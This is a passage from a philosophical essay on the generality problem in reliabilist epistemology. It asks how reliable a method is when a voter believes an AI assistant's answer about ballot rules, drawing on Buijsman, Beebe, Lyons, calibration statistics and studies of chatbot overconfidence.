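Buijsman's remedy is to keep the method broad but restrict the range of evaluation by content and by input. If a system labels a picture "hammer", we should look at the cases where it applies that label and those where it should have but didn't. Among these, we should count only cases with inputs similar to the actual one.

He applies this to software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. A 2018 study found accuracy of around 99 per cent for white men and as low as 65.3 per cent for the worst-served group. A user who simply believes the output forms her belief in the same way every time. But if we judge reliability by the software's accuracy on similar faces, her belief is justified when the photograph shows a white man and not when it shows someone from the worst-served group.

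Buijsman considers counting only normal cases, but finds that none of the definitions of "normal" he considers works well. If normal cases are those covered by the training data, ordinary situations can be left out. If they are the cases designers expect the system to handle, designers can expect too much or too little. He suspects they expected too little of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which handled many more tasks than expected. In the everyday sense, most faces are normal, including many that the gender software got wrong.

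He also insists that we mustn't choose the range by looking at where the method succeeds. Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but a range containing only that problem would be absurdly small. A reasonable range would include 2 × 3, where the method fails.

To say which inputs are similar, we need a measure of distance. Buijsman points to one that takes the difference between two cases on each variable, divides it by how much that variable usually varies, and adds up the results. For example, if two loan applicants' incomes differ by $10,000 where the usual variation is $20,000, and their ages differ by five years where the usual variation is ten, each difference contributes 0.5, so the distance between the applicants is 1.

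It is much less clear how to measure how similar two questions about voting are. Questions about different states may differ by only a word or two, so if we judge similarity by wording, we have to include every state when we score the crude assistant that tells every voter yes, and it fails. It passes if we count questions as similar only when they ask about the same law, because then we score it only on questions about Maya's state.

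Buijsman wouldn't want the crude assistant to pass, and he excludes it by also requiring that the method's success over the range be no accident. For an AI system, this means roughly that the success comes from the system's training. An assistant that always says yes succeeds in Maya's state by luck. But then this requirement is what excludes the crude assistant, when we wanted the range to do that, and Buijsman leaves a full account of the requirement for later.

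So the choice of description has largely become a choice of range. Believing the assistant is right in 140 of 200 cases if we count only questions about voting rules, and believing the assistant on voting rules has the same rate if we count all its cases. For any narrow description of this kind, some range gives the broad description the same rate. Whether Maya passes still depends on whether we count the 200 voting questions or the 50 rewordings, and Buijsman says only that the range should be reasonably large but not too large.

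The remedy still lets people agree about what Maya did while they argue about which cases to count, and it keeps facts she had no access to out of the description of her method. It also gives a partial rule, since we have to start from the content of her belief and can't pick the range of cases to get the verdict we want.

### Which system a success rate belongs to

Magnus would object earlier, since he argues that it makes no sense to state a single percentage of true outputs for chatbots. We can't infer one chatbot's accuracy from another's record, and the same chatbot changes as engineers adjust it, sometimes between major updates. Its accuracy also depends on the topic and on how the user words the prompt. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have mocked in public, it may have improved in general, or its makers may only have fixed that answer.

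Other sources besides chatbots also change in reliability over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Matthew Frise, that believing the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. Forecasts still have a success rate, but we have to say which years we mean, and perhaps the same is true of chatbots.

Suppose that in October researchers ask three chatbots the same 100 questions about voting logistics. The first gets 4 wrong, the second 10 and the third 31, so 15 per cent of all the answers are wrong.

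Magnus is right that a single figure would mislead here. On voting logistics, by the 90 per cent standard we used for Maya, believing a chatbot fails, believing the second chatbot just passes, and believing the third fails badly. But a rate for one chatbot, on one topic, in one month does make sense, because researchers could measure it in this way. We can't apply that figure to another topic or another month without further evidence.

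Even "one chatbot" is ambiguous. Suppose the researchers reached the third chatbot through a developer interface, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, and that this version lacked some of the public website's safeguards. The 31 errors would then come from a method few voters use. The website might do just as badly, but the researchers would have to test it separately to find out.

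Suppose the company behind the third chatbot corrects those 31 answers in November. The October figure would no longer describe what a user gets, and Magnus's question about fixes would apply. Better answers to the test questions wouldn't guarantee better answers to other questions.

"This system" could mean a brand, a particular version of a model, or the whole product a voter opens on a given day, with its safeguards and instructions. Maya's friend doesn't choose between these when he says that the AI told her so, and Maya may not know which version she used. On Buijsman's approach, an update she can't notice leaves her method unchanged, but we still have to decide which versions to include in the range. Test results for the version she used would fit her case best, but there may be few of them. We would have more data if we included older versions, though some of it would be about a product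 that no longer exists.

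## The view that the method is trusting this answer in these conditions

Defenders of a narrower description would describe Maya's method as believing the assistant about a postmark rule when it answers a short, clear question, rather than simply as believing the assistant. They would include these conditions because how often the assistant is right depends on them.

The main reason for including the conditions in the method is that leaving them out wastes evidence. Suppose an election volunteer passes on an AI assistant's answers to 200 questions about voting rules. She knows that the assistant is right 93 per cent of the time overall, so she is 93 per cent confident in each answer and expects about 14 errors. The answers actually contain 60. If she had also known that the assistant was right only 70 per cent of the time on voting rules, she would have been foolish to keep using the overall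 rate.

To score the volunteer's confidence, we count a true answer as 1 and a false one as 0, square the gap between this number and her confidence, and average the squares over all the answers. Lower scores are better. She scores 0.263 if she is 93 per cent confident in every answer, and 0.21 if she is 70 per cent confident in every answer. She scores 0.187 if she is 96 per cent confident in the 50 answers to Maya's question and its rewordings, and 61 per cent confident in the other 150. Her score improves each time she allows for another factor that affects accuracy.

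Those who prefer the broad description can object that Maya, unlike the volunteer, knows none of these rates. But this objection is weak coming from process reliabilists, because Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know how reliable their methods are. If a woman sees poorly at dusk, her beliefs about distant road signs are worse at dusk, even if she has never noticed the difference.

### Beebe's rule for where to stop

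A defender of narrow descriptions needs to say how narrow they should be. James Beebe proposed a rule for this in 2004. Dutant and Olsson explain the rule and then argue against it in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013).

The first part of the rule draws on David Marr's work on vision. Marr held that to explain a system that processes information, we have to say what problem it solves, what procedure it uses and how its physical parts carry the procedure out. Beebe uses the first two levels. He counts a type as a candidate for the method behind a belief only if all its instances meet three conditions:

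- they solve the same type of information-processing problem;
- they use the same procedure to solve it;
- they take place in systems with the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic mental capacities.

"Seeing" fails these conditions, because people use many different procedures when they see. But endlessly many candidates meet them. If a way of recognising trees meets all three conditions, so does that same way used on Wednesdays.

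The second part of the rule gets rid of the Wednesdays. Let C be a candidate method and F some feature that only some of its instances have. F is statistically relevant if

P(true | C and F) ≠ P(true | C)

A feature F is statistically relevant to a method if the method yields true beliefs at a different rate when F is present. A method is homogeneous if no statistically relevant feature divides it. Beebe's rule is to take the broadest homogeneous method that the event belongs to. When someone recognises a tree, the description of the method should usually include the light and the distance, because they affect the success rate, but not the day of the week, which doesn't.

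For Maya, the topic is relevant because the assistant's rate falls from 93 to 70 per cent on voting rules, and her particular question is relevant because the rate then rises to 96. Suppose again that both errors come from the 10 long, rambling versions of the question. Length is then relevant too, since the assistant is right in 8 of those 10 versions and in all 40 short ones. Maya typed a short version, so her method has a rate of 100 per cent. If nothing else affects the rate, we stop adding conditions.

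The rule is appealing because it sets a limit on how much detail to add, and we can apply it without first deciding whether the belief is justified. But it goes further than the volunteer's example supports. She would be wasting evidence she had, whereas Beebe counts every factor that makes a difference, whether or not anyone knows about it.

### Why the rule doesn't stop soon enough

Lyons's example of a person who multiplies by adding shows the trouble. On all the problems from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10, he gets one right out of 100, because 2 + 2 happens to equal 2 × 2. On problems with numbers up to 5, he gets one right out of 25, or 4 per cent. With numbers up to 3 he gets 11 per cent, with numbers up to 2 he gets 25 per cent, and on 2 × 2 alone he gets 100 per cent. Each restriction changes the rate and is therefore statistically relevant, so under Beebe's rule we must keep narrowing until his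 method is "adding to solve 2 × 2". That method is perfectly reliable, yet his belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is plainly not well formed.

Dutant and Olsson prove that this happens whenever the rule gives an answer. Believing the assistant on voting rules, for example, yields 140 true beliefs and 60 false ones. The true beliefs form a subgroup with a rate of 100 per cent, and the false beliefs form one with a rate of zero. Both rates differ from the method's overall rate of 70 per cent, so the method isn't homogeneous. The same reasoning applies to any method that yields both true and false beliefs, so only methods that always succeed or always fail can be homogeneous. Every true belief therefore comes from a perfectly reliable method and every false belief from a perfectly unreliable one. Beebe's three conditions don't prevent this, because any subgroup of a method that meets them will meet them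 too.

Making the rule less sensitive does not solve the problem. If we ignore a factor unless it moves the rate across the 90 per cent pass mark, Maya's true belief still passes, because the rate for voting rules is below the mark and the rate for the subgroup of true beliefs is above it. We could instead ignore a factor unless it changes the rate by some minimum amount. If the minimum is less than 50 percentage points, the collapse returns, because any rate is at least 50 points away from either 100 per cent or zero. On voting rules, for example, the rate for the false beliefs is 70 points below the overall rate. A minimum of 50 points or more would make us ignore almost everything that matters.

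A better repair comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability gave Beebe the idea of homogeneity. Salmon allowed only subgroups that we can pick out without referring to the outcome. If the outcome of interest is drawing a red ball from an urn, he allowed "every third draw" and "every draw with the left hand", but not "every draw of a red ball". Beebe left this restriction out. With it, we can no longer divide the assistant's answers into the true ones and the false ones.

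But Dutant and Olsson show that other unwelcome factors are still allowed. In their example, Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple, which is a bad method that works much better near maples. "Near maples" describes a place and doesn't mention whether Smith's belief is true, so it seems to be allowed. If someone insists that it refers indirectly to the outcome, we can replace it with "where there were maples a few seconds ago" or "near a certain sort of DNA". The crude assistant that tells every voter yes benefits in the same way, because believing it in a place that accepts late ballots is a method that never fails.

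They argue that the rule measures the wrong thing. If we account for every factor that affects the outcome, we get the probability that this belief, in this situation, will be true. In lucky enough circumstances, that probability is high even for a badly formed belief. The volunteer's score has the same limitation. She would score best by being certain that the 140 true answers were true and the other 60 false, but that score would not show whether the voters who believed her had formed their beliefs well.

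Even where the rule stops, it may have two stopping points. Suppose the assistant errs only when a question is both long and about a law that changed recently. Maya's question is short and about a settled law. "Believing it on short questions" leads to a true belief 100 per cent of the time, and so does "believing it on settled law". Neither method includes the other, and broadening either would let in errors, unless we allow the odd description "short or about settled law". So there is no single broadest homogeneous method.

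Restricting the rule to categories that appear in scientific laws would exclude both "near maples" and "true beliefs". But psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same event differently, so we would have to choose between them.

### Kampa's repair and Tolly's objection

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, agrees that Beebe's rule fails, but thinks one more condition can save it. A narrower method may replace a broader one only if it involves a narrower problem, procedure or kind of system, so a difference in success rate isn't enough.

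Suppose someone forms five beliefs by the same procedure, in answer to the same type of problem, and three are true. Beebe's rule separates the three true beliefs from the two false ones, but Kampa's rule doesn't, because the two groups differ only in their results. On Kampa's rule, all five beliefs therefore come from one method, whose beliefs are true 60 per cent of the time. For the same reason, we can't narrow a method by adding the date or the time of day.

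One of the two objections Kampa considers is that we could describe the problem, procedure and system so exactly that only one event ever fits, even without mentioning dates. He replies that someone else could still solve the same problem in exactly the same way, so the method is repeatable even if nobody repeats it. This reply helps only if a method's reliability depends partly on what would happen in cases that never arise.

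The other objection is that a person may use the same procedure to look at a tree in good light and in bad light, so the new condition seems to leave out the light. Kampa answers that we identify a problem partly by its inputs, and good light supplies different inputs, so the surroundings do count.

Tolly (2019) argues in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* that the repaired rule is no better than the original. On one reading, it describes methods far too narrowly, and on the other, it leaves unclear what reliabilism implies about particular beliefs.

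Maya's case suggests how both could happen. If different inputs create different problems, each rewording of her question may set a new problem, and we could divide the 50 versions into 50 methods. If small differences in input don't matter, we have to decide which differences are small. We wanted the rule to tell us whether a question about postmarks sets a different problem from one about voter registration, but we can't apply the rule until we know that.

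### A numerologist identifies an elm

A narrow description can also make a foolish belief look well formed without a statistical rule. Conee and Feldman show this with a case against an earlier proposal, under which two events belong to the same method only if they share every feature that helped cause the belief.

Smith and Jones both look at an elm leaf with 54 tiny notches along its edge. No other tree in the area has leaves like it. Smith knows what elms look like and concludes that the tree is an elm. Jones believes, for no reason, that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the notches, divides by six, which he calls his "tree number", and gets nine, so he also concludes that the tree is an elm.

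On the narrow description, Smith and Jones each use a method that starts from this exact sight and ends in the belief that the tree is an elm. Only elms look exactly like this, so neither method ever fails, and Jones's belief counts as just as well formed as Smith's. Conee and Feldman think process reliabilism was supposed to distinguish the two. To do so, a reliabilist has to describe Jones's method more broadly, as something like identifying trees by numerology, which would usually go wrong.

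The same thing can happen with an assistant. Suppose that Ravi believes its answers whenever they contain an eight-letter word, because he thinks eight is lucky. He asks about his ballot, sees the word "postmark" and believes the answer. If the assistant is right in 98 per cent of answers that contain "postmark", then his method is very reliable when we describe it as believing answers that contain this word. But he would also have believed an answer that contained "deadline" or "November", and the assistant may be much less accurate in those.

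I expect most people to prefer the broader description of Ravi, because it includes what he would have done with other answers. The narrow description would fit much better if a user had tested the assistant, found it good on postmark rules and weak on registration, and trusted it accordingly. This suggests that a condition belongs in the method only if the person responds to it and would have acted differently without it. That restriction deals with Ravi and Jones, but it also removes most of the narrow view's advantage in Maya's case, because she would have believed the assistant about voter registration as well.

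### Theorems and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics makes the problem with narrow descriptions especially clear. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI warned in the accompanying notes that some of the results not yet written in computer-checkable form might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Less than 24 hours after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

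Suppose Lena opens one of the manuscripts on the first day, reads the abstract and believes the theorem, which is true. If her method is "believing this manuscript's theorem", it can give her only one belief. A true theorem is a necessary truth, meaning that it could not have been false. So her method could not fail, even if the proof were gibberish.

The three withdrawn manuscripts make this problem worse, because a theorem can be true even if its proof contains an error. If one of the three theorems is true, then on this description, a reader who accepted it because of a faulty proof also used a method that can't fail.

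Safety faces the same difficulty. In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn describe a man called Sam, whose broken calculator classifies every number as prime. He enters 131,071 at random and believes the output that it is prime. The number is prime, so his belief is safe on Sosa's version of safety.

Williamson answers that Sam's method could just as easily have given him a false belief about a different number. Roland and Cogburn reply by adding a benevolent demon who ensures that the broken calculator shows only correct answers. Sam could then no longer easily get a false belief from it, so Williamson's answer no longer explains what is wrong with relying on a broken calculator.

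A narrow description of the method can hide the risk of error even when we count other beliefs the method could produce, as Williamson and Pritchard do. In *Global Safety*, Hirvelä (2019) adapts a case of Goldman's in which Tom has a fever and a box of thermometers, only one of which works. He picks that one at random, and it correctly shows 38.2 °C. "Reading this thermometer" is a safe method, like "reading this clock" at the station. But Tom could easily have picked a broken thermometer, and it seems clear that he doesn't know his temperature.

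If Lena picked her manuscript at random, her position resembles Tom's, although her odds were probably far better. OpenAI withdrew only 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts on the first day. That figure isn't the manuscripts' error rate, since readers had little time to find mistakes in one day, and a theorem may be true even if its manuscript contains a mistake. It isn't the model's error rate either. "Believing a manuscript that OpenAI chose to post" is a different method from "believing whatever the model writes about an open problem", and the posted results covered fewer than a tenth as many problems as the model had tried.

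Hirvelä proposes counting only beliefs that the person could have formed by the same competent method in the same inquiry. This deals with a calculator that produces answers at random, because someone asking for 12 × 13 could easily have got 157 instead of 156. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, doubts that this or any other proposal can correctly settle which beliefs to count. A fine description of the person's basis may include too few other beliefs to reveal luck, and a coarse one may include so many that hardly anyone counts as knowing anything.

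Zhao discusses a case close to Maya's. Mia walks into a sports bar and asks a customer how a football match ended. He knows that it was a draw and tells her so. The fans in this bar are reliable about who won or drew, but they often get the exact score wrong, and he might easily have told her a score. Intuitively, Mia knows that the match was a draw. She could easily have formed a false belief if her basis is "what a fan in this bar said", but not if it is "a fan's statement that the match was a draw". The narrow description gives the better verdict here, while the broad one does in the thermometer case.

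A computer-checked proof gives a reader a much better method without any such adjustment. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or axioms by fixed rules. "Believing theorems whose proofs pass the checker" covers a great many theorems, and it works because the checker would have rejected a proof with a false step. This procedure also differs from believing an abstract, so we can treat it separately even under Kampa's condition. The reader still has to know that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the abstract. If nobody has compared the two, the checked proof may establish something slightly different from what Lena believes.

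### What testers can measure about one answer

Voters can't run a proof checker on a postmark rule, so they have to rely on success rates, and the rates for narrow methods are harder to measure. Treat the 50 rewordings as a random sample of the ways in which Maya might have asked her question. The assistant got 48 right. The standard error, which measures how much such a rate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

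√(0.96 × 0.04 / 50) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval suited to rates near the top of the scale (the Wilson interval) runs from about 87 to 99 per cent. So the test doesn't establish that the assistant passes the 90 per cent mark on Maya's question. For the 10,000 questions of every kind, the standard error is only about a quarter of a point. To get it down to half a point for her question, testers would need about 1,500 rewordings.

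The point where the data run out is a poor place to stop narrowing the description of Maya's method, because her method would then become narrower whenever somebody ran a larger test, even though nothing about her had changed.

An assistant can also attach a confidence score to each answer. Developers can ask the model for a probability, or run the question several times and count how often the answers agree. They can also train the model with the squared penalty that we used for the volunteer. If the chance that an answer is true is p and the model reports q, its expected penalty is

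p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p.

Scores are calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers given a score of 80 per cent are true, and likewise for every other score. Scores that are calibrated overall can still be misleading for particular kinds of question. Suppose the assistant gives a score of 80 per cent to 100 answers about deadlines and 100 about identity documents. If 95 of the answers about deadlines and 65 of those about identity documents are true, the scores are calibrated over all 200 answers, but 15 points too low for deadlines and 15 points too high for identity documents.

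Multicalibration is a stricter standard that deals with such cases. Testers list groups of questions, which may overlap, such as those about deadlines, those from Kansas and those in Spanish. The scores are multicalibrated if they are approximately calibrated within every group. To achieve this, a program finds a score that is off on average within some group, shifts it there by the size of the error, and repeats. The process has to end, because every correction reduces the average squared error. For example, correcting a gap of 5 points among 1 per cent of the answers reduces it by 0.05² × 0.01, or 0.000025. The average squared error can't start above 1 or fall below zero, so at most 40,000 corrections can reduce it by that much or more.

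This makes the choice of description matter less. Suppose Maya believes answers because they have a multicalibrated score of 96 per cent. Among questions about deadlines, about 96 per cent of the answers with this score are true. The same holds for questions from her state and for every other group on the list that is large enough to test. People who use different groups among these to describe her method will agree on how often it yields true beliefs.

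But somebody has to choose which groups go on the list, and the choice can change the score for Maya's answer. If voting questions are the only group listed, a score of 70 per cent for all 200 answers is calibrated, and so is a score of 96 per cent for the 50 versions of Maya's question and 61 per cent for the rest. These two sets of scores put her answer on opposite sides of the pass mark. Also, none of this applies to Maya unless she sees the score and responds to it.

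We can't solve the generality problem by asking for a guarantee about each individual question. Suppose that testers ask 10,000 different questions once each, and the assistant gets 96 per cent right. It may have had a 96 per cent chance on every question, or it may always get the same 96 per cent of the questions right and the other 4 per cent wrong, with no pattern to show which are which. The test results would look the same either way, but the rate for any single question would be 96 per cent in the first case and either 100 per cent or zero in the second. Statisticians have proved a similar, more general result. If exact cases almost never recur, and we assume only that the cases are a random sample, then any procedure that guarantees a trustworthy range for each individual case must give ranges too wide to be useful.

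One useful assumption is that similar questions have similar success rates. Buijsman's range of similar cases is informative about the case in hand only if this assumption holds. Testers can also put the same question to an assistant many times. If it answers yes to Maya's question in all 100 runs, they can be fairly sure that its answer is stable, but an assistant that always gets the law wrong would be just as stable. To find out whether the answer is correct, they would have to look up the law in her state, and then they could tell her themselves whether her ballot will count.

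## The view that the method is responding to fluent, confident text

Ravi's trust in eight-letter words suggested that a condition belongs in the method only if the person responds to it. Some philosophers build their whole answer on this idea, holding that the method is whatever a person's mind does with what reaches it. On this view, the assistant's accuracy on voting rules can't be part of Maya's method, because it never reached her. She saw a confident, well-written paragraph that quoted a rule. If she believed it because it sounded like the work of someone who knew, then her method was responding to fluent, confident text, and she would have used the same method on a leaflet or a forum post.

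### Alston's one operating function

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, argued that facts about a person's psychology determine the method. Whenever someone forms a belief, he thought, a mechanism in the mind follows what he called a function, a rule that pairs inputs with beliefs based on only some features of the input. When a man recognises a maple, the function might depend on the shape of the leaves but not on how rough the bark looks. Someone who recognised the same tree by its bark would be using a different function.

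The same goes for reasoning. Suppose Sam believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that John is well, and concludes that John will come. The argument is valid, but Sam may instead be disposed to draw this conclusion from any two beliefs about John. Alston held that exactly one such function is at work in a normal case, and that its reliability is the one that counts. We can test which it is by giving Sam other premises about John, including some that don't support the conclusion, and seeing what he infers. Alston thought that such tests could give fairly solid but not conclusive results. He also thought that reliabilists would have to give up their view if there were no fact about which function is at work.

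We could test Maya in the same way, by giving her the assistant's answer in clumsy, hesitant prose and then the original smooth prose with an irrelevant rule in place of the real one. If she doubts the clumsy version and believes the smooth one, she is responding to the style. She might instead be responding to both the style and the rule. Alston suggested that when two mechanisms would each have produced a belief on its own, the belief is justified if either of them is reliable enough.

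Conee and Feldman agree that such facts narrow the choice of method, but deny that they leave only one function. They used the comparison with boiling a pot of water to make this point. When Smith looks at her maple, one function leads from this exact leaf shape to the belief that a maple is near. A broader one leads from many similar shapes to that belief, and a third, broader still, leads from leaf shapes in general to beliefs about maples, oaks and elms. Her response to this leaf is part of her general skill with trees, so she exercises all three functions at once. Likewise, if Maya tends to believe confident paragraphs about ballots, this may just be part of a tendency to believe confident paragraphs. Our test could show that she responds to style, but it could not pick out one of these functions as the relevant one.

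Alston sometimes assumed that functions are as specific as possible, so any difference the mind registers makes for a different function. Conee and Feldman reply that each function would then normally produce only one belief, which brings back the trouble with Lena's theorem. They also consider using whichever function appears in the best psychological explanation of the belief. But they doubt there is a single best explanation, because a narrow one is more useful for some purposes and a broad one for others.

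### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

Lyons (2019), in *Algorithm and Parameters*, also looks to psychology for the method, but he adds a rule for how finely to divide it.

He starts with algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures for getting from an input to an output. Different algorithms can produce the same answer. We can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table, by adding one of them repeatedly, or by working through the digits in columns. Psychologists already study when people use different algorithms for one task. Many of them think, for example, that we can read a word aloud either by recognising it whole or by turning its letters into sounds. But nobody thinks that we use one algorithm to recognise ukuleles and another to recognise candles.

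This needs some defence against Conee and Feldman, since we could treat recognising dogs and recognising cats as two functions, each with its own algorithm. Lyons allows the split only if separate mechanisms could do the two jobs. If any damage that stopped you from recognising dogs would also stop you from recognising cats, you use one algorithm for both. By this test, Maya almost certainly has no special algorithm for believing paragraphs about ballots, because it is hard to imagine an injury that would destroy that ability but leave her able to believe paragraphs about parking.

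Defining a method by its algorithm alone makes methods too broad, because a person may use the same algorithm when drunk as when sober. Lyons therefore adds parameters, which are psychological variables that change how the mind processes a wide range of inputs, in a way that psychological laws describe. Attention, mood and the strength of a feeling of knowing are all parameters in this sense, which is unrelated to the parameters of a language model. Two beliefs are formed by the same method if and only if they are formed by the same algorithm with the same parameter values.

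Lyons applies this to an uncle who comes to believe, from watching Fox News, that immigrants are planning to destroy America. The uncle's method consists of hearing the words, understanding them and accepting the claim, not of "watching television" or "watching Fox News". Its parameters include his motives and how well the claim fits his other beliefs. His fondness for the channel is also a parameter if it makes him readier to accept what he hears, but the channel's name is not.

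"Responding to fluent, confident text" is therefore shorthand for understanding a paragraph and accepting it while certain variables have certain values. For Maya, these may include how easily she takes in the prose, how sure it sounds to her, and her wish for her ballot to count. The assistant's brand matters only through her feelings about it. A voter who struggles with English might use a different method on the same paragraph, because it wouldn't seem fluent to her.

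### Why truth is not a parameter

Beebe's rule collapsed because it included every factor that affects the success rate, and truth is such a factor. Lyons doesn't count truth as a parameter because it makes no difference to what happens in the mind. If the assistant tells two voters, one in Ohio and one in Oregon, in the same words that a late ballot will count, they may process the sentence in the same way even if it is true in only one state. Reliability isn't a parameter either, since it concerns how often the results are true, not how the mind produces them. We therefore can't divide Maya's method into a perfectly reliable one that yields her true beliefs and a wholly unreliable one that yields her false ones.

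A parameter also does not have to affect accuracy. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition takes longer with larger numbers, so the size of the numbers is a parameter even if the person never makes a mistake. The factors that affect an assistant's accuracy can therefore differ from the parameters of the reader's method. A recent change in the law may make the assistant less accurate without affecting how Maya reads its answer. She may also read the answer differently if it is two sentences longer, even if the added sentences make it no more accurate.

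One difficulty is that fluency comes in degrees. If every slight difference in fluency makes a new method, hardly any method will have more than one actual instance. Lyons answers that reliability depends on what would happen in other cases. If someone tosses a coin once, gets heads and then destroys it, the coin need not have been biased, even though 100% of its tosses came up heads. He also says we could group the values of a parameter into ranges and fix these in advance, so that nobody chooses them to suit a particular case. But he doesn't work out how wide the ranges should be. Maya's method may have a different success rate if the range for "confident" includes "probably" than if it includes only "definitely".

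### Whether all bare answers share a method

Buijsman used Lyons's scheme to argue that someone who believes every label a computer gives to unseen pictures is using a single method, because nothing she can see distinguishes the easy pictures from the hard ones.

The conclusion is reasonable for one-word labels, but it doesn't extend to all bare answers. A chatbot could answer Maya's question with "Yes", "Yes, definitely", "I think so", or four smooth sentences that repeat the claim. None of these gives her an argument or evidence. The chatbot's accuracy isn't a parameter because she can't see it, but she can see the wording and length. If either changes how she processes the answer, these bare answers fall under different methods. Confidence probably does change it, as the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) suggests, and length may too.

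Some of these methods would also be better than others. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They marked which answers contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might". Answers with a hedge were wrong 64 per cent of the time, and those without one 40 per cent. Someone who believed every answer would thus form a true belief 36 per cent of the time when the answer was hedged and 60 per cent of the time when it was not.

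Both methods would fall far short of Maya's 90 per cent mark, though the missing details made many of the questions unusually hard. So the distinction that Buijsman's argument overlooks can be real and still be of little help to the user.

### How chatbots broke the link between style and expertise

Judging a text by its style makes some sense, because the style is some evidence that the content is right. Magnus explains that a reader can often tell from an account of particle physics that the writer knows some physics. He borrows the term "interactional expertise" from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who use it for fluency in the language of a field. Some people pick up the language without understanding much, but most people who learn to talk like physicists also learn some physics.

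Magnus argues that chatbots break this link. Their developers train them to produce text that resembles existing text, so they can write like an expert whether or not what they write is true. People use "certainly" and "perhaps" to express different degrees of confidence, but he holds that a chatbot's use of such words is independent of the claims it makes.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose people have written 1,000 web pages about tenancy law, and experts wrote half of them. If 80 per cent of the experts' pages and 10 per cent of the others are fluent, fluency has a likelihood ratio of 8 as a sign of expertise, and experts wrote 400 of the 450 fluent pages. Suppose also that the experts' pages are right 95 per cent of the time and the others half the time, whether or not they are fluent. Then 405 of the fluent pages, or 90 per cent, are right, compared with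 72.5 per cent of all the pages, so a reader who believes only the fluent pages just reaches the pass mark.

Now suppose that a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about tenancy law and gets 700 right. It writes fluently in 99 per cent of its true answers and 98 per cent of its false ones. As a sign of truth, its fluency has a likelihood ratio of

0.99 / 0.98 ≈ 1.01

which is almost worthless. There are 693 true answers among the 987 fluent ones, or 70.2 per cent, so a reader who believes only the fluent answers gains a fifth of a percentage point.

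Owen, a tenant, believes any fluent text about tenancy law. While he reads only the human pages, 90 per cent of the beliefs he forms are true. If he also starts reading the chatbot's answers, the figure falls to 1,098 out of 1,437, or 76 per cent, and his method no longer counts as reliable, although nothing in his mind has changed. Lyons deliberately leaves open which surroundings to use when measuring a method's reliability, so anyone who adopts his scheme still has to decide whether to judge Owen by the text that was around when he acquired the habit or by the text he reads now.

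Real chatbots may be slightly better than this. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 88.9 per cent of the right answers and 75.3 per cent of the wrong ones contained no hedge, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.18. A reader who starts at even odds should be only 54 per cent confident that an unhedged answer is right. Magnus therefore exaggerates a little when he calls the tone independent of the claims, at least for these models.

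There is also evidence that style lost its value as a sign of quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints, which are papers that scientists post before peer review. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence and word length, and used later publication as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. Complexity isn't quite the same as fluency, and the data end in June 2024, so they reflect much older models. Still, the AI-assisted papers would have misled a reader who kept treating complex prose as a good sign.

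### Should a careful system suffer for its readers' habits?

This view can seem unfair to a good AI system. On Maya's figures, 300 of the 500 fluent, confident texts about rules are true. Suppose that 50 of the 500 came from her assistant, which got 35 right, and that its developers then improve it until it gets all 50 right. The rate for her method rises only from 60 to 63 per cent. Her belief about her ballot still fails, even though her assistant is now never wrong about such things, because she would also have believed false texts from other sources if she had read them.

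The reply is that a method is bad if it would also lead someone to believe bad sources. For the same reason, Lyons gives no credit for getting 2 × 2 right to a person who adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. If Maya would have been just as quick to believe a confident forum post that said the opposite, she was lucky to be reading the assistant. Her method is bad even if the assistant is reliable, just as a patient who believes anyone in a white coat is gullible even if the doctor is excellent.

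I find this convincing about Maya, but the same reasoning can make a bad system look good. Suppose another voter reads 950 fluent pages from election offices, of which 931 are true, and 50 fluent answers from a careless chatbot, of which 25 are true. If he believes them all in the same way, his method succeeds 95.6 per cent of the time. His beliefs therefore pass even when they come from the chatbot, which is right only half the time. Lyons accepts a similar result for a birdwatcher with a generally good way of identifying birds, whose beliefs are justified even about a species she always gets wrong. That may be right about the birdwatcher, but it is much harder to accept in a test of legitimate influence, where the chatbot would pass because the election offices are accurate.

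Both results assume that the reader treats every source alike. If Maya trusts her assistant more than forum posts, and so accepts what it says more readily, then she uses different methods on them. Her method with the assistant would cover only the sources she trusts to the same degree, perhaps including her state's election site, and it might well count as reliable. But her trust could come from the assistant's friendly tone as easily as from its record. If she trusted a worse assistant just as much, she would be using the same method on both.

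Readers can also stop relying on style. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a freelancing website that in April 2023 gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers couldn't tell who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the worker got a callback fell by 52 per cent, and it fell further among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the site, rose by 22 per cent.

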